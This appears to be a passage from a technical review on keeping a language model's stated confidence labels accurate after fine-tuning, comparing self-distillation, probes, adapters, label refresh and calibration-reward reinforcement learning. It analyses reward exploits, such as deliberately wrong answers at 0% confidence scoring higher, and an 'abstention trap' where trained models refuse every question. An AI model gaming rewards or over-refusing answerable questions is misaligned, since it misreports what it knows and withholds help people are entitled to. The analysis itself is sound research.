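The first term rewards the correct answer. The second penalizes the student (the model being trained) for moving its token probabilities away from the teacher's. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the difference between two probability distributions. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ controls how sharply peaked the distributions are before they are compared.

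The table compares self-distillation with methods that constrain the weights directly, each at its best setting.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay (shrinks weights toward zero) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from a saved copy's weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects weights judged important) | 94.8% | 82.6% |
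| Adapter | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation reduced new learning by about one point and prevented most of the forgetting. Stronger elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on known facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy on known facts ended at about 95% with self-distillation and 85% to 86% without it.

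The penalty seems to work by preserving the relative probabilities of competing answers. Applying it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, whereas applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

Self-distillation solves only half the problem for confidence labels. Suppose the model still states 100% confidence on the old facts and 0% on the new ones after training. Its Brier score would be 0.22 on the old facts and 0.95 on the new ones after standard fine-tuning, compared with 0.09 and 0.93 after self-distillation. The labels on the new facts are wrong under both methods because the model has learned those facts.

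The benefit was less clear on ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and tested it on 229 well-known facts. They report a loss of 7.4 points for standard fine-tuning and 1.7 for self-distillation, but they measured both from the highest accuracy any run reached at any epoch. Measured from their own starting points, the standard run lost 2.6 points, about six questions, and the self-distilled run gained 3.1. A gain also makes the old labels inaccurate, but they then understate what the model knows, which is safer than overstating it.

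A different form of self-distillation did badly in a comparison by Fu and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on other trivia and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Update method | Trained questions | Other trivia | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 60.3% | 79.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 99.2% | 45.2% | 36.8% |
| Self-distillation from a teacher shown a demonstration | 52.9% | 56.5% | 36.7% |
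| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 56.0% | 58.7% | 63.9% |
| Correcting wrong answers within the model's own responses | 83.2% | 62.6% | 65.3% |

The last method keeps the wording of the model's own response, replaces the answer if it is wrong, and trains only on the words that give the answer. Accuracy held on other trivia but still fell by 14.5 points on mathematics. A developer who checks only questions similar to the training data could therefore miss stale labels on other subjects.

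### Training only on what the model knows

If a model doesn't need new facts, the developer can remove them from the training data. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea from short questions to long responses. Its most effective method, Recall Rewrite, used a stronger model to split each training response into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The stronger model then rewrote each response without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

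The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 3,468 responses and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The reference source supported 56.2% of the model's claims after training with Recall Rewrite, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the model refused 252 requests instead of 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to 2,000 (calculated from the percentages).

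Filtering out only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. In a controlled comparison with equal numbers of responses and refusals in each training set, the share of supported claims in the biographies was 51.8% when all the factual claims in the training set were known, 39.5% when half were, and 39.1% when none were. The responses differed somewhat in length, which could explain part of the difference.

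Any conclusion about labels here is an inference, because Becker and colleagues did not measure confidence or compare success rates before and after training. Removing unknown facts should prevent the largest changes, but some labels could still go stale. The tuned model refused some questions about well-known subjects, so a high confidence label on those questions would be wrong. Training only on well-known facts can also suppress weaker knowledge. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, it reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to 5%, while standard fine-tuning on known and unknown facts left it at about 14%.

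### Smaller steps when the loss is high

Adjusting the learning rate can also protect old knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* derives an upper limit on how much one training step can increase the loss on old tasks:

C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where L is the loss on the current batch of examples and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The paper's method, FINCH, makes the learning rate η proportional to 1/√L, which keeps the first term constant. It therefore takes small steps while the new material is unfamiliar and larger ones as the model learns it. The proof covers plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a more complex optimizer.

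Qwen3-4B learned facts about 200 invented authors almost equally well with FINCH (83.3%) and standard fine-tuning (83.5%). Its average score on four general tests rose by 0.1 points with FINCH and fell by 9.6 with standard fine-tuning. FINCH helped less with stated confidence. The Brier score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, worsened by 9.1 points with FINCH and by 14.7 with standard fine-tuning.

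Lost knowledge probably explains only a small part of the 9.1 points, because accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 2.6 points. If a right answer becomes wrong while the model's confidence c stays the same, the Brier penalty on that question rises by c² − (1 − c)² = 2c − 1, which is at most 1. Losing 2.6% of the answers could therefore add at most 2.6 points. Assuming both tests scored the same answers, the rest must come from changes in stated confidence, or from gains and losses that cancelled in the accuracy figure.

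This agrees with the gentler update by Fu and colleagues, which preserved accuracy but not AUROC. Protecting a model's knowledge keeps more of the old labels valid, but the model's stated confidence may no longer match them.

### Training confidence outside the answering model

A separate confidence predictor, like Yax and colleagues' adapter, gives a stronger guarantee. Training it cannot make the labels stale as long as the answering weights, prompt and sampling settings stay fixed, because then p1 = p0. The labels still contain sampling noise, and the predictor can still make mistakes.

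The simplest predictor is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) fits a linear probe to stored hidden states, which doesn't require training the language model. In one comparison, the probe had a Brier score of 0.11 for Olmo-3-7B, while the model's verbalized confidence had a score of 0.27. The difference was much smaller for gpt-oss-20b, at about 0.09 to 0.10 for the probe and 0.12 for verbalized confidence. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) applies a probe to Llama 3.1 8B's activations across the question, any supporting text and the finished answer, so that a system can withhold answers with low scores.

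A probe can use only the information already in the frozen hidden states. *ConfTuner* (2025) raises this objection and instead trains the model's own weights, so that the final hidden state can carry more information about confidence. However, this training may also change the model's answers.

An adapter is a compromise, because it can change the hidden states and still be switched off. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) used adapters to train confidence on graded answers. They found that a thousand examples were enough to outperform the baseline methods, and that good performance required training through the model's internal features. Many models could also estimate the uncertainty of other models, so the confidence predictor need not share weights with the answering model.

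According to a post on the Nous Research forum, *Do Language Models know what they know?*, this training disrupted the original model's behavior, and Kapoor and colleagues added a KL penalty to counteract the disruption. Like the penalty in self-distillation, it discourages the tuned model from departing from the original. The penalty limits changes in the answers but does not rule them out, so the labels would stay only approximately valid. Switching the adapter off while the model answers avoids these changes altogether.

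Leaving a confidence adapter on can make a model less accurate. The adapter from *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* lowered Qwen2.5-7B's trivia accuracy in Fu and colleagues' tests. It also cut accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, from 81.1% to 50.4%. But accuracy on MMLU rose from 68.7% to 70.9%, so someone running only one general test could have missed the damage.

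The guarantee also requires that the model answer before any confidence statement appears in its context. Otherwise the model is answering a different prompt from the one used to measure the labels, even if the weights are the same. An adapter takes more computation than a probe, because the system has to process the text again with the adapter on, while a probe can reuse the hidden states from the original answer.

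The confidence adapter may still work when moved to an updated version of the answering model, but *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports that this depended on using each version's existing output layer instead of a separately trained one.

### Does confidence training leave the answers alone?

Training a model on confidence values alone can change its answers. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, this training led Llama 3.2 3B to write longer solutions and check its own work. The effect was strongest when the model was unsure. Its outputs with the lowest stated confidence were nearly five times as long as the untuned model's average.

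A control with random confidence labels suggests that the content of the labels caused most of this change. On GSM8K, the untuned model's responses averaged 227 tokens. After training, they averaged about 239 tokens with random labels and 289 with correct ones. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 68.7% to 69.2% to 71.3%, but these differences are small for a test of about 1,320 questions.

Higher accuracy makes the original labels too low. On GSM8K the average discrepancy was less than three points, which is small compared with the fall in calibration error from 0.21 to 0.06. The 15-point gain on MATH-500 would have left labels for those problems far too low. The size of the effect also depends on the model, since Qwen2.5-1.5B gained only 1.4 points on MATH-500.

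Jang and colleagues' training method includes an optional KL penalty on the reasoning and answer, but they left it out of their main runs. When the model stated its confidence after answering, accuracy was higher without the penalty. A developer who wants the labels to stay valid may therefore have to give up some of the improvement in accuracy.

In Fu and colleagues' judgment-only training, only the smallest model got worse, losing 14 points. The six larger models, with 1.5 billion parameters or more, changed by at most 3 points, and most of those changes are small enough to be noise on a test of 1,000 questions. However, the averages don't show how many individual questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

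Later training can also make larger models less accurate. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on facts and then on judgments. Its answers exactly matched the reference 73.5% of the time at one learning rate, but only 8.6% at twice that rate. Some of the drop may reflect a change in answer format rather than lost knowledge, but users would still get far fewer correct answers than the labels implied.

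### When each approach fits

Freezing the answering model and training a separate probe or adapter is the best way to add confidence estimates to a finished model. It is the only approach here that keeps every label valid by design, but the system must be able to run the extra component and keep it from affecting the answers.

When the goal is to change a model's style or format, restricting the trainable weights or removing unfamiliar facts from the training data can preserve most of its existing knowledge. Self-distillation is better suited to adding a limited set of facts. The developer still needs new labels for those facts and should check whether the model's stated confidence on facts it already knew has changed.

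None of these methods is enough for a model that must learn many new facts and state its confidence in the same output, using the same weights. A frozen model cannot learn the facts, and protecting old knowledge does not keep the labels on new facts accurate, because those labels become less accurate as the model learns the facts better.

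## Does recomputing the labels after training solve the problem?

When a model has to learn new facts, some old labels become wrong however gently the developer trains it. The direct remedy is label refresh, which means remeasuring success rates on the updated model and training its confidence to match them. The developer doesn't need to know why the success rates changed, because the new measurements reflect facts gained, facts lost and changes in how the model answers.

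### The procedure and its cost

1. Train the model on the new answers.
2. Sample K answers per question from the updated model, with the prompt and settings that users will get.
3. Grade the answers and set each label to the share that are correct.
4. Train the model to state these labels.
5. Sample and grade again. If the success rates have moved by more than sampling noise can explain, use the new results as labels and repeat step 4.

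The labels have to come from the final version of the answering model, because one more pass through the data can change how well a confidence score works. *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports that a score's ranking quality fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal.

Step 5 is included because confidence training can change the model's answers. A developer who trains confidence in a separate adapter, and switches that adapter off while the model answers, can stop after refreshing the labels once.

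The number of answers to generate and grade is the number of questions times the number of samples per question times the number of rounds. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each of the 87,622 training questions in TriviaQA, for a total of 876,220. Three rounds would require about 2.6 million answers. That is 131 million tokens at 50 tokens per answer, or 5.3 billion at 2,000 tokens per answer, a plausible length for a model that reasons first.

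A developer can check for further drift without relabeling everything. Sampling ten answers to each of 1,000 randomly chosen questions takes about 1% of the work of a full round, and it gives a usable estimate of the average drift once the developer subtracts sampling noise.

### Two early versions

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) call successive versions of a model M_t and M_{t+1}, where each step is a complete training cycle rather than one pass through the data. In one of their methods, they sampled ten answers per question from M_t and trained M_{t+1} to begin its answers to known questions with a phrase such as "I'm about 90% confident", where the percentage was M_t's success rate. In this notation, a stale label is M_t's success rate stated by M_{t+1}, and refreshing the labels means measuring M_{t+1}'s success rate before training M_{t+2}.

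Yang and colleagues compared models before and after a single cycle and left longer sequences to future work. Their results suggest that a second measurement would have produced somewhat different labels. LLaMA2-Chat-13B's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73.7% to 69.8% after training with numerical confidence. On 1,000 questions that it had originally answered without error, its accuracy after training was 96.0%.

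Cheng and colleagues sampled new answers after training but apparently kept labels that described the initial model. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on half of a refusal-tuning dataset, then sampled the tuned model's answers to the other half. They used these answers to build preference pairs, each with a response to encourage and one to discourage. The pairs favored a correct answer over a refusal for questions labeled as known, and a refusal over a wrong answer for the rest.

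Training on these pairs reduced over-refusal. The tuned model correctly answered 39.3% of test questions, compared with 28.6% after ordinary refusal tuning on the full dataset. Refusals of questions marked as unknown fell from 46.2% of the test set to 38.6%. The newer answers may have helped, but so may the change of training method.

The same paper includes an extreme case of mismatched labels, taken from a different model. With its own labels, Llama either answered correctly or refused a question marked as unknown 74.8% of the time. The figure was 69.0% with labels from Mistral 7B and 61.9% with labels from Baichuan2 7B. However, the borrowed sets also contained more refusals, which alone would make the model more cautious.

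### Judgment training after a knowledge update

Fu and colleagues tested something close to recomputing the labels. They fine-tuned seven models on trivia answers, which lowered AUROC in six, and then trained each updated model to judge whether it could answer a question. They also gave the initial models the same judgment training without the new facts. The table shows results on held-out questions, calculated from the reported changes. A false "yes" is a "yes" to a question that the model gets wrong.

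| Model | AUROC after facts | AUROC after facts, then judgments | AUROC after judgments only | False "yes" rate, before → after judgment training on the updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.503 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 1% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.494 | 0.777 | 0.784 | 62% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.519 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 18% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.682 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 36% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.766 | 0.830 | 0.792 | 59% → 79% |
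| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.829 | 73% → 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.634 | 0.735 | 0.717 | 70% → 95% |

Judgment training raised AUROC above its original level in every model and reduced the accuracy gained from the new facts by at most one point. In a second comparison of the six Qwen sizes, AUROC also recovered at every size, to between 0.763 and 0.833, but the updated models ended slightly below those that had received only judgment training.

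Part of these gains comes from learning the judgment task at all, since the models had never been trained on it. Isolating the value of fresh labels would require training the same updated models on the old labels, and neither comparison includes such a run.

The last column shows that judgment training increased the rate of false "yes" judgments in five of the seven models, a weakness that AUROC doesn't measure. Llama 3.1 ended up answering "yes" for 98% of the questions it got right and 95% of those it got wrong. Its scores still ranked questions fairly well, but the usual cutoff of 0.5 barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

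One likely cause is the choice of questions. After a successful update, a model can answer nearly all the questions it trained on, so fresh labels for them are nearly all "yes". In one of Fu and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-7B answered 96.6% of the training questions correctly but only 67.9% of held-out ones. A model that learned to state 96.6% confidence on every question would be overconfident by 29 points on the held-out ones, which would add 0.082 to its Brier score there. A refresh should therefore include many questions the model was not trained to answer.

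### Where fresh labels did not help

Two LLaMA-2 models learned the new answers, but their AUROC was 0.500, which is chance level, after training on the facts, after judgment training, and after both. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on correctness is not always enough to produce a useful judgment.

A model that gives every question the same score also gets an AUROC of exactly 0.500, so the judgment training may have failed. Cheng et al. and Yang et al. both taught LLaMA-2 chat models to refuse selectively, which would be impossible if such models had no usable information about what they know. The failure may therefore come more from this training setup than from LLaMA-2 itself.

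The Llama 3.1 8B results show why step 5 should measure accuracy as well as confidence. In the comparison of two learning rates, one run had a higher AUROC after training on facts and judgments (0.836 against 0.749), but only 8.6% of its answers still matched the reference exactly.

### Correcting the model's own answers

Fu and colleagues' full method changes both the answer training and the confidence training. For the answers, they sample 32 responses to each question from the current model. If a response names the wrong answer, they replace only those words. Asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, the model may produce a sentence that names Charlotte Brontë. The corrected sentence names Jane Austen and keeps everything else. The loss for one response is

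−Σ log P(aᵤ | question, preceding text, a₁ … aᵤ₋₁),

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer. The surrounding words add nothing to the loss, so the model has less reason to change its style.

This is the gentler update from the earlier comparisons, which preserved held-out accuracy but not AUROC. It may be gentler partly because of other settings, since it used one epoch instead of the five in standard fine-tuning, and a fifth of the learning rate.

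### One confidence adapter for many checkpoints

During the answer training, the researchers save a series of checkpoints, numbered 0 to T. They then train a single confidence adapter on all of them. At each checkpoint the knowledge weights stay fixed, and the label y records whether that checkpoint answers the question correctly (1) or not (0). The loss is

−(1 / (N(T + 1))) × Σ log P(y for question q at checkpoint t),

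where N is the number of questions, the sum runs over every question and checkpoint, and P is the probability that the adapted model gives to the right judgment, "yes" or "no".

This design discourages the adapter from memorizing a number for each question. Suppose a model gets a question wrong at two checkpoints and right at the next six. An adapter that uses only the question must give the same confidence at all eight checkpoints. Its best choice is 75% "yes", which gives an average loss of 0.56. An adapter that can detect from the hidden states whether the model has learned the fact could bring the loss close to zero. Early checkpoints also supply "no" labels that the final model would not produce.

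The last stage uses reinforcement learning to make the model reason briefly, judge whether it can answer, and then either answer or explain why it can't. The table shows results on held-out questions as Fu and colleagues added each stage to Qwen2.5-7B. A false "no" means the model says it can't answer a question that it gets right.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | False "yes" | False "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
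| Initial model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| Corrected-answer training | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| Adding the confidence adapter | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| Adding reinforcement learning | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

The adapter accounts for most of the recovery. Across four random seeds, the version without reinforcement learning had an average AUROC of 0.777 (standard deviation 0.009). Its average accuracy was 67.5%, so the rise to 69.9% in the table is probably due to a lucky seed.

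The ablation doesn't show that training on many checkpoints is better than an ordinary refresh, because it has no adapter trained only on the final checkpoint. The closest comparison is the 7B model in the seven-model experiment, where judgment training after the update raised AUROC by 0.100 over the initial model, compared with 0.082 for the adapter here. The data and the answer training differed, so this comparison is inconclusive too. The main argument for using many checkpoints is that reusing the adapter takes less work than refreshing it as the model continues to change.

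The benefit carried over to other question sets without further training. Scores rose from 0.768 for the initial model to 0.810 for the full system on SelfAware, and from 0.665 to 0.733 on Natural Questions. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with Natural Questions as the training data, the gain was much smaller, from 0.629 to 0.647.

Reinforcement learning improved AUROC but made the scores less useful as graded confidence. On Qwen3-8B, the scores moved to nearly 0 or 1, so a developer could no longer change the cutoff to get higher accuracy on fewer answers. The rewards also depend on a target for whether the model can answer. If the target is "cannot", a correct answer loses 0.5 points, while a valid explanation for declining earns 0.5. An outdated target would therefore train the model to decline a question it could now answer.

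### Three updates in a row

Fu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of old and refreshed confidence. They split 5,000 trivia questions into three groups and taught them to Qwen2.5-7B one group at a time. They froze one copy of the confidence adapter after the first round and retrained another in every round. They used the same 1,000 held-out questions for every test.

| Round | Accuracy on the new group, before → after | Held-out accuracy | Frozen adapter: AUROC | Frozen adapter: false "yes" | Retrained adapter: AUROC | Retrained adapter: false "yes" |
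|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% → 97.2% | 65.9% | 0.798 | 45.5% | 0.798 | 45.5% |
| 2 | 67.6% → 93.8% | 64.4% | 0.776 | 68.8% | 0.800 | 20.2% |
| 3 | 63.1% → 93.8% | 66.1% | 0.754 | 75.2% | 0.797 | 19.5% |

By the third round, the frozen adapter gave confidence scores above the 0.5 cutoff to three quarters of the questions that the model got wrong, although held-out accuracy was almost the same as in the first round. Its ranking of the questions declined much less. This happens when an update raises most confidence scores together, which pushes many wrong answers over the cutoff but leaves the order of the questions unchanged.

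A rough calculation can separate the two effects if the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal spread. Between the first and third rounds, the distance between the curves shrank by 0.21 standard deviations, from 1.18 to 0.97. The scores of wrong answers rose by 0.79 standard deviations relative to the cutoff, so the change in level was nearly four times the loss of separation.

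The experiment doesn't show why the scores rose. Fine-tuning often raises a model's token probabilities whether or not its answers improve, and an adapter that had learned to use such signals would then produce higher confidence scores.

The retrained adapter's low rate of false "yes" judgments probably came with more false "no" judgments. Fu and colleagues don't report its false "no" rate, but under the same assumption it would have risen from about 14% in the first round to 38% in the third. Recomputing the labels preserved the ranking, but the cutoff still shifted, this time making the adapter less likely to answer "yes".

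A developer could correct the frozen adapter's level without retraining it by grading some new answers and choosing a new cutoff. If the new cutoff lowered the adapter's false "yes" rate to 19.5%, it would accept about 54% of the model's correct answers in the third round, compared with 62% for the retrained adapter. Retraining therefore gains an estimated eight percentage points over changing the cutoff alone.

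The test also doesn't show whether the model still knew the first group of facts after learning the third, because it gives accuracy only for each new group. The labels on the first group may therefore have gone stale again. Keeping every label current means resampling the earlier groups too. With ten answers per question, this takes about 100,000 answers over the three rounds, compared with 50,000 for labeling each group once.

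### Does the loop settle?

Training on fresh labels can change the answers, which makes those labels stale in turn. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyzed a general version of this problem, in which a prediction influences the outcome it describes. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose the bank retrains its model on the results, again and again:

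θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimizes the average loss on data from D(θ_t).

Here θ_t is the model's parameters in round t, and D(θ_t) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. A model is stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use produces the same model. A model with confidence labels is stable if its success rates after training on the labels match them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a model to state confidence c on a group of questions changes its success rate on them to 0.3 + 0.4c. The developer starts with a label of 0.2 and recomputes it after each round of training.

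| Round | Label | Success rate after training on it | Extra Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.380 | 0.0324 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.452 | 0.0052 |
| 2 | 0.452 | 0.481 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.481 | 0.492 | 0.0001 |

The label approaches 0.5, the value that another round leaves unchanged (0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5). Each round shrinks the label's distance from 0.5 to 40% of what it was, so one or two refreshes remove nearly all of the penalty.

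The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which this always happens. The loss must curve upward everywhere by at least γ (strong convexity), and its gradient must change by at most β per unit change in the parameters or the data (joint smoothness). A unit change in the parameters must also shift the data distribution by at most ε. If

ε < γ/β,

repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a factor of εβ/γ each round. In the toy example the squared error gives γ = β = 2 and the assumed response gives ε = 0.4, so the factor is 0.4, as in the table.

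Without these conditions, the loop may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever as the model is retrained. A language model could behave somewhat like this if it checked its work when its confidence was low but became careless when it was high. Jang and colleagues' model did write much longer solutions when its stated confidence was low, though there is no evidence that this effect is strong enough to produce a cycle.

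Using older measurements can stop some cycles. Suppose that training on a label c produces a success rate of 1 − c. Starting from 0.2, the refreshed label jumps to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and keeps alternating. If the developer instead trains on the average success rate from all rounds so far, the label reaches 0.5 after two rounds and stays there. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining with data from earlier versions converges for a broader class of problems. Fu and colleagues also use earlier versions, but they pair each label with the checkpoint that produced it and never average old labels with new ones.

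A stable result isn't necessarily a good one, either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the one with the greatest loss. If the toy response is changed to 0.2 + 0.6c, refreshing again leads to a label of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that always stated 100% would be overconfident, but it would be right 80% of the time instead of 50% and have a better Brier score of 0.20.

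### Why language models have no such guarantee

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the convergence guarantee disappears if any of the three assumptions fails. Strong convexity fails for a language model because its loss has no single lowest point in the space of its weights, and nobody has measured ε for confidence training.

Many settings of the weights can produce the same stated confidence but different answers. Because there is no single minimum, the setting that training reaches depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples and when the developer stops. The toy example assumes that a label determines the success rate, which may not hold for a real model. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem in terms of a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This doesn't remove the difficulty if the predictions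 are only the confidence statements, because those don't determine the answers.

Sampling noise also keeps the labels changing even after the model has settled, so the stopping rule can't require them to stop. It has to be based on the drift that remains after subtracting this noise.

Confidence training has often had little effect on what a model knows. In Fu and colleagues' seven-model comparison, judgment training after the update changed average accuracy by at most one point. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to predict their own behavior, including their chance of answering correctly. They measured most labels once, on the initial model. Recomputing the labels periodically during training took much more compute and made no significant difference to the results. Their training taught no new facts, however,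 so this result doesn't justify skipping the refresh after a knowledge update.

Zeng and colleagues had mixed results with refreshed labels in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict how often an edit to a prompt would change its answer. With refreshed labels, it scored 0.047 above the untrained model on that task, compared with 0.066 below without refreshing. But its average over nine kinds of self-prediction was worse with refreshed labels, at 0.098 below the untrained model compared with 0.062 below without refreshing.

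Larger changes do occur. Jang and colleagues obtained a 15-point gain on MATH-500 from confidence training alone. In Fu and colleagues' second comparison of the Qwen sizes, judgment training after the update cut the smallest model's share of exactly matching answers from 16.9% to 13.1%. Fu and colleagues' three rounds don't test whether such changes fade over repeated rounds, because each round added new facts. A direct test would repeat the sampling and confidence training several times without new answers and track the drift on individual questions.

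## What changes when labels are computed during training?

A label refresh measures the model only after training has changed it. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers throughout training, so those scores can also set the target for its stated confidence. This target is on-policy, meaning that it comes from answers sampled from the current model.

### A reward that follows the success rate

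Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, answer, discuss its uncertainty and then state a confidence c between 0 and 1. A grader sets z to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays

z − (c − z)².

An answer at full confidence scores 1 if it is right and -1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0.

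Let p be the current probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)².

For a given probability p of answering correctly, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and that reward is p². If training raises p from 0.2 to 0.7, the best confidence also rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and there is no stored label to go stale. The expected reward for honest confidence rises from 0.04 to 0.49, so the model is still rewarded for becoming more accurate.

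The correctness term is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer at 0% confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its best possible expected score is −p(1 − p). This is zero when p = 0 and −0.24 when p = 0.6, so the absurd answer would beat an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success.

Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward for correctness removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, provided the confidence score uses a proper scoring rule (one that gives the best expected score for honest confidence) with bounded penalties. This does not work for the logarithmic rule, because its penalty for a confident error has no limit. If a right answer earns one point and the penalty uses natural logarithms, a model with a success rate below about 65% would score higher on average by giving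 a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

The model states its confidence after answering, so p here is the chance that this particular answer is right. That chance can differ between two answers to the same question, but a label computed from ten samples is the same for both.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would see some it could not reliably answer. For each question, they sampled 32 responses and made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

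| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier | ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, then a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

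The third row resembles a label refresh, since its classifier learned from graded answers by the finished model. The classifier did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, it did slightly better than RLCR on mathematics, with a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.17. RLCR doesn't need a second training stage or a second model, but these results don't show that it gives more accurate confidence on familiar kinds of question.

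After training on HotpotQA, RLCR's advantage over the classifier was on the other datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that learning to match a success rate that changes during training may teach a more robust skill, but they did not test this. They did test removing the written discussion of uncertainty, and RLCR's Brier score on the other datasets worsened from 0.21 to 0.26, close to the classifier's 0.27. The discussion may therefore explain most of RLCR's advantage. Even 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence.

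The same reward remains in use. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps it and adds a confidence statement about the reasoning process.

### Refusal with a moving boundary

Refusal training can also use current measurements of what the model knows. At each training step, *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) samples eight responses to a question and checks whether any is correct. If at least one is, it treats the question as one the model can answer, so a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer or a refusal gets −1. If none is correct, a refusal gets 1 and a wrong answer gets −1.

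This boundary is generous because a model that answers a question correctly one time in ten has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and if it succeeds at least once, a refusal is penalized as much as an error. The chance is 34% with four attempts and 81% with sixteen, so the number of samples also determines how cautious the model should be. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 32.2% of questions correctly after training with four samples, 42.7% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen.

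Labels computed during training can also reinforce the behavior they measure. Suppose a model would answer a question correctly half the time if it tried, but it refuses 90% of the time. Each response then has a 5% chance of being correct, so 66% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer. In those groups, the reward favors refusal even though the model could answer correctly half the time.

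Gao and colleagues observed a related "abstention trap" under a fixed reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. Early in training, many groups contained only errors and refusals, so refusals earned more than the group average. In some runs the model eventually refused everything. All its responses then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a plain correctness reward, which scores a refusal no better than a wrong answer, and the other half use the moving boundary. In the second, all questions use the moving boundary. When the researchers used only the correctness reward in the first stage, the model stopped refusing altogether. It never started again because there were no refusals left to reinforce.

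The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on Natural Questions.

| Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| R-Tuning, with labels measured before training | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Correctness reward only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed reward with refusal | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

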